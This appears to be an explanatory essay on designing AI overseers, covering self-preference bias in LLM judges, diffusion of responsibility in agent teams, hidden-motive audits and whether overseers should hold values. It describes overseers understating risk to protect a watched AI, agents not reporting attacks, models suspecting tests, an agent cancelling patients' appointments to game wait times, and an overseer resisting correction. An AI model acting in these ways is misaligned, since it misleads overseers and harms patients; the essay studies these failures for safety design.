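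The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. It says some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### An overseer that takes the other AI's side

If an overseer is an ordinary agentic model, it may have preferences about the AI it watches. For instance, it might want that AI to keep running, and so understate a risk when a high estimate would get the AI shut down.

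None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human, which is some indirect evidence about how AI overseers might behave. But nobody had assigned these agents to watch one another, and most were pursuing something the attack might give them. Their silence shows that capable agents don't reliably report each other unprompted, which is a much weaker claim than that an AI employed as a monitor would cover for other agents.

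Protecting another AI in this way requires a goal. Developers could look for it by asking the overseer to estimate, twice from the same record, how much harm the agent's action would do if it went ahead. One copy would come with a note that a high estimate will lead to the agent's deletion, and the other with a note that the estimate is only for an archive. The harm doesn't depend on what happens to the agent afterwards, so an honest predictor should give the same answer both times. If the estimate fell when deletion was at stake, something other than the evidence would be influencing it. A model that suspected a test could still hide the difference.

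### Leaving the problem to somebody else

An overseer can also fail because it treats a danger as outside its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine cooperating agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide whether to exceed the cost limit or let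 more patients die.

Teams detected a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

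Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had an AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for about 84% of the original difference. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because a more cautious agent might both test more and treat more patients. In the news task, the three behaviours explained much less of the difference.

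The attempted remedies are the most interesting part for anyone designing an overseer:

| Change to the team | Gain over an ordinary team, sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A written safety specification | 15 points |
| One agent responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26 points |
| Both together | 32 points |
| For comparison, a single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The agent responsible for safety could change any file, including those written by other agents. On its own, this worked better with some models than others, and only the combination was reliable. Reviewers who had to approve each programmer's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did reviewers explicitly told to consider the safety of the whole system. In a third set of tasks, Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals for clients who sometimes wanted something unethical. The results were similar, and an independent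 ethics lead did better than a single agent.

This is a warning about overseers like the one in Codex, which approves or denies one request at a time. When each part of a task is reviewed separately, it can end up with nobody responsible for the whole task. However, all the models came from one company, and the reviewers were colleagues on the project, not outsiders checking it.

A pure predictor has no sense of responsibility to lose. It answers whatever query the scaffold sends, and the scaffold can send one about the complete system every time, regardless of who else might be responsible for checking it. But if nobody has written that query into the code, the predictor will miss the same patients the team did, and it won't flag the omission unprompted.

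### Preferring one's own work

When developers build a monitor from the same model as the agent, the model evaluates its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's tests, although none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Larger comparisons of AI judges have less consistent results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against their own answers, and three showed no clear bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that also handle images and found that all of them favoured themselves, and that models built on Alibaba's Qwen also tended to favour one another.

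Some of this apparent self-preference is only error. A model that wrongly calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will write 54 and later judge 54 to be the better answer, without recognising it as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for such mistakes by comparing judges with stand-ins of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell from 54% to 20%. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the eleven models still showed a clear self-preference.

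*CAREBench* (2026) gives AI judges a task closer to an overseer's work, deciding whether a model's response puts a child at risk. The judges showed no strong tendency to be lenient with models from their own family. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that self-preference may be weaker when a judge is looking for harm than when it is choosing the better of two essays.

Self-preference doesn't require goals, so LawZero's Predictor could show it too. If the Predictor and the agent learned from similar data, both might wrongly classify a certain command as safe. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't correct this error, because the error doesn't come from reward. Suppose an agent runs a harmful command by mistake in 5% of its tasks. If an overseer with unrelated weaknesses missed 10% of these commands, it would reduce the rate to 0.5%. If an overseer prone to the same errors as the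 agent missed 60%, it would reduce the rate only to 3%. This is a good reason to train the overseer separately from the agents it watches, even if the company's own model is the most capable one available.

### The case for an overseer with values

An overseer that cared about people might do better than a goalless one in cases that rules handle badly. Suppose an agent that schedules hospital appointments discovers that waiting times look shorter if it cancels the appointments of patients who are hard to reach. The hospital allows cancellations. If the scaffold queries a predictor only about data leaks and deleted records, the predictor will correctly report no risk. An overseer that wanted patients to get better might question why these patients were disappearing from the schedule.

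An overseer that cared about the outcome might also persist. If an employee stopped reading its alarms, it could collect more evidence, explain the danger differently or tell somebody else, whereas a predictor would display the same 4% every day. If Soares is right about long tasks, defenders need this kind of persistence as much as attackers do, because an overseer that gives up after one question would struggle to restrain agents that keep trying for days.

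Srinivasan and colleagues provide the closest thing to experimental support. The arrangement that protected patients made one agent responsible for the outcome and gave it the authority to act on it. Agents that judged only what they were given did not reliably help.

The argument about misuse is the most serious. An overseer without goals serves whoever controls it. If a government asked it which of a newspaper's employees was probably talking to a critic of the president, it would give an honest estimate. LawZero leaves misuse out of its guarantee, and a guardrail is little protection when the person misusing the system also sets its limits. Surveillance states have always needed large numbers of people, some of whom refuse orders, work slowly or talk to journalists. A state that replaced them with a million copies of an obedient predictor would no longer face that resistance. An overseer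 with good values could refuse, as current models already refuse some harmful requests. On this view, removing an overseer's values makes it more dangerous if the wrong people control it, even though it makes it safer otherwise, and nobody can guarantee who will control it.

### Whether anyone could check those values

The reply is that all of this depends on the values being good, which nobody can yet verify. Anthropic tested its translation tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Even so, an AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motive only 12–15% of the time with the tool, and less than 3% of the time without it.

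That is real progress, but not nearly enough for an overseer. Suppose training left 100 of every 1,000 overseers with a bad hidden motive, and an audit detected 15% of those 100 and never rejected a good one. Of the 985 that passed, 85 would still have the motive. The chance of picking a bad one would fall only from 10% to 8.6%.

Observing the overseer's behavior in tests doesn't solve the problem, because models often suspect they are being tested. In tests of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, the tool found signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. The tool found such signs 26% of the time on a standard set of programming problems, but less than 1% of the time in ordinary conversations. The tool's descriptions may be wrong, but such a large difference between tests and real use is hard to dismiss.

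Willingness to refuse orders makes a good overseer valuable, but it would also make a bad one harder to stop. An order to stand down might come from a would-be dictator or from an engineer who has found a fault, and the overseer has to tell them apart. If it mistakes the engineer for the dictator, it will resist a correction it needs. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake, whereas a government employing thousands of human officials can expect them to disagree about what is right.

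Predictors need to be verified too, but nobody can calculate LawZero's safety bound in practice, so people would have to take a Predictor's honesty partly on trust. A Predictor that misjudges harm will allow or block the wrong actions. But unless training has produced a hidden planner, it won't try to stop people from replacing it, whereas an overseer with bad values and the authority to act might.

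People could get some of the benefits of values without building values into the overseer. A scaffold can repeat a warning until a named person deals with it, and can query a predictor with broad questions, such as whether patients would object to a decision if they knew about it. Several institutions could share control of the limits, so that no single one could turn the system against its critics. These measures are worth having, but they fail when the institutions fail, which is when an overseer's refusal would matter most.

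Another possibility is to have an overseer with values investigate and report problems, including ones nobody had asked about, but leave a predictor and fixed rules to decide what to block. The evidence on teams gives some reason to doubt that this would work. When Srinivasan and colleagues told programmers to pass safety concerns to the project manager, who would decide what to do, this did not reliably close the gap. But those programmers had other work to do, and an agent whose only job was to look for problems might report more of them.
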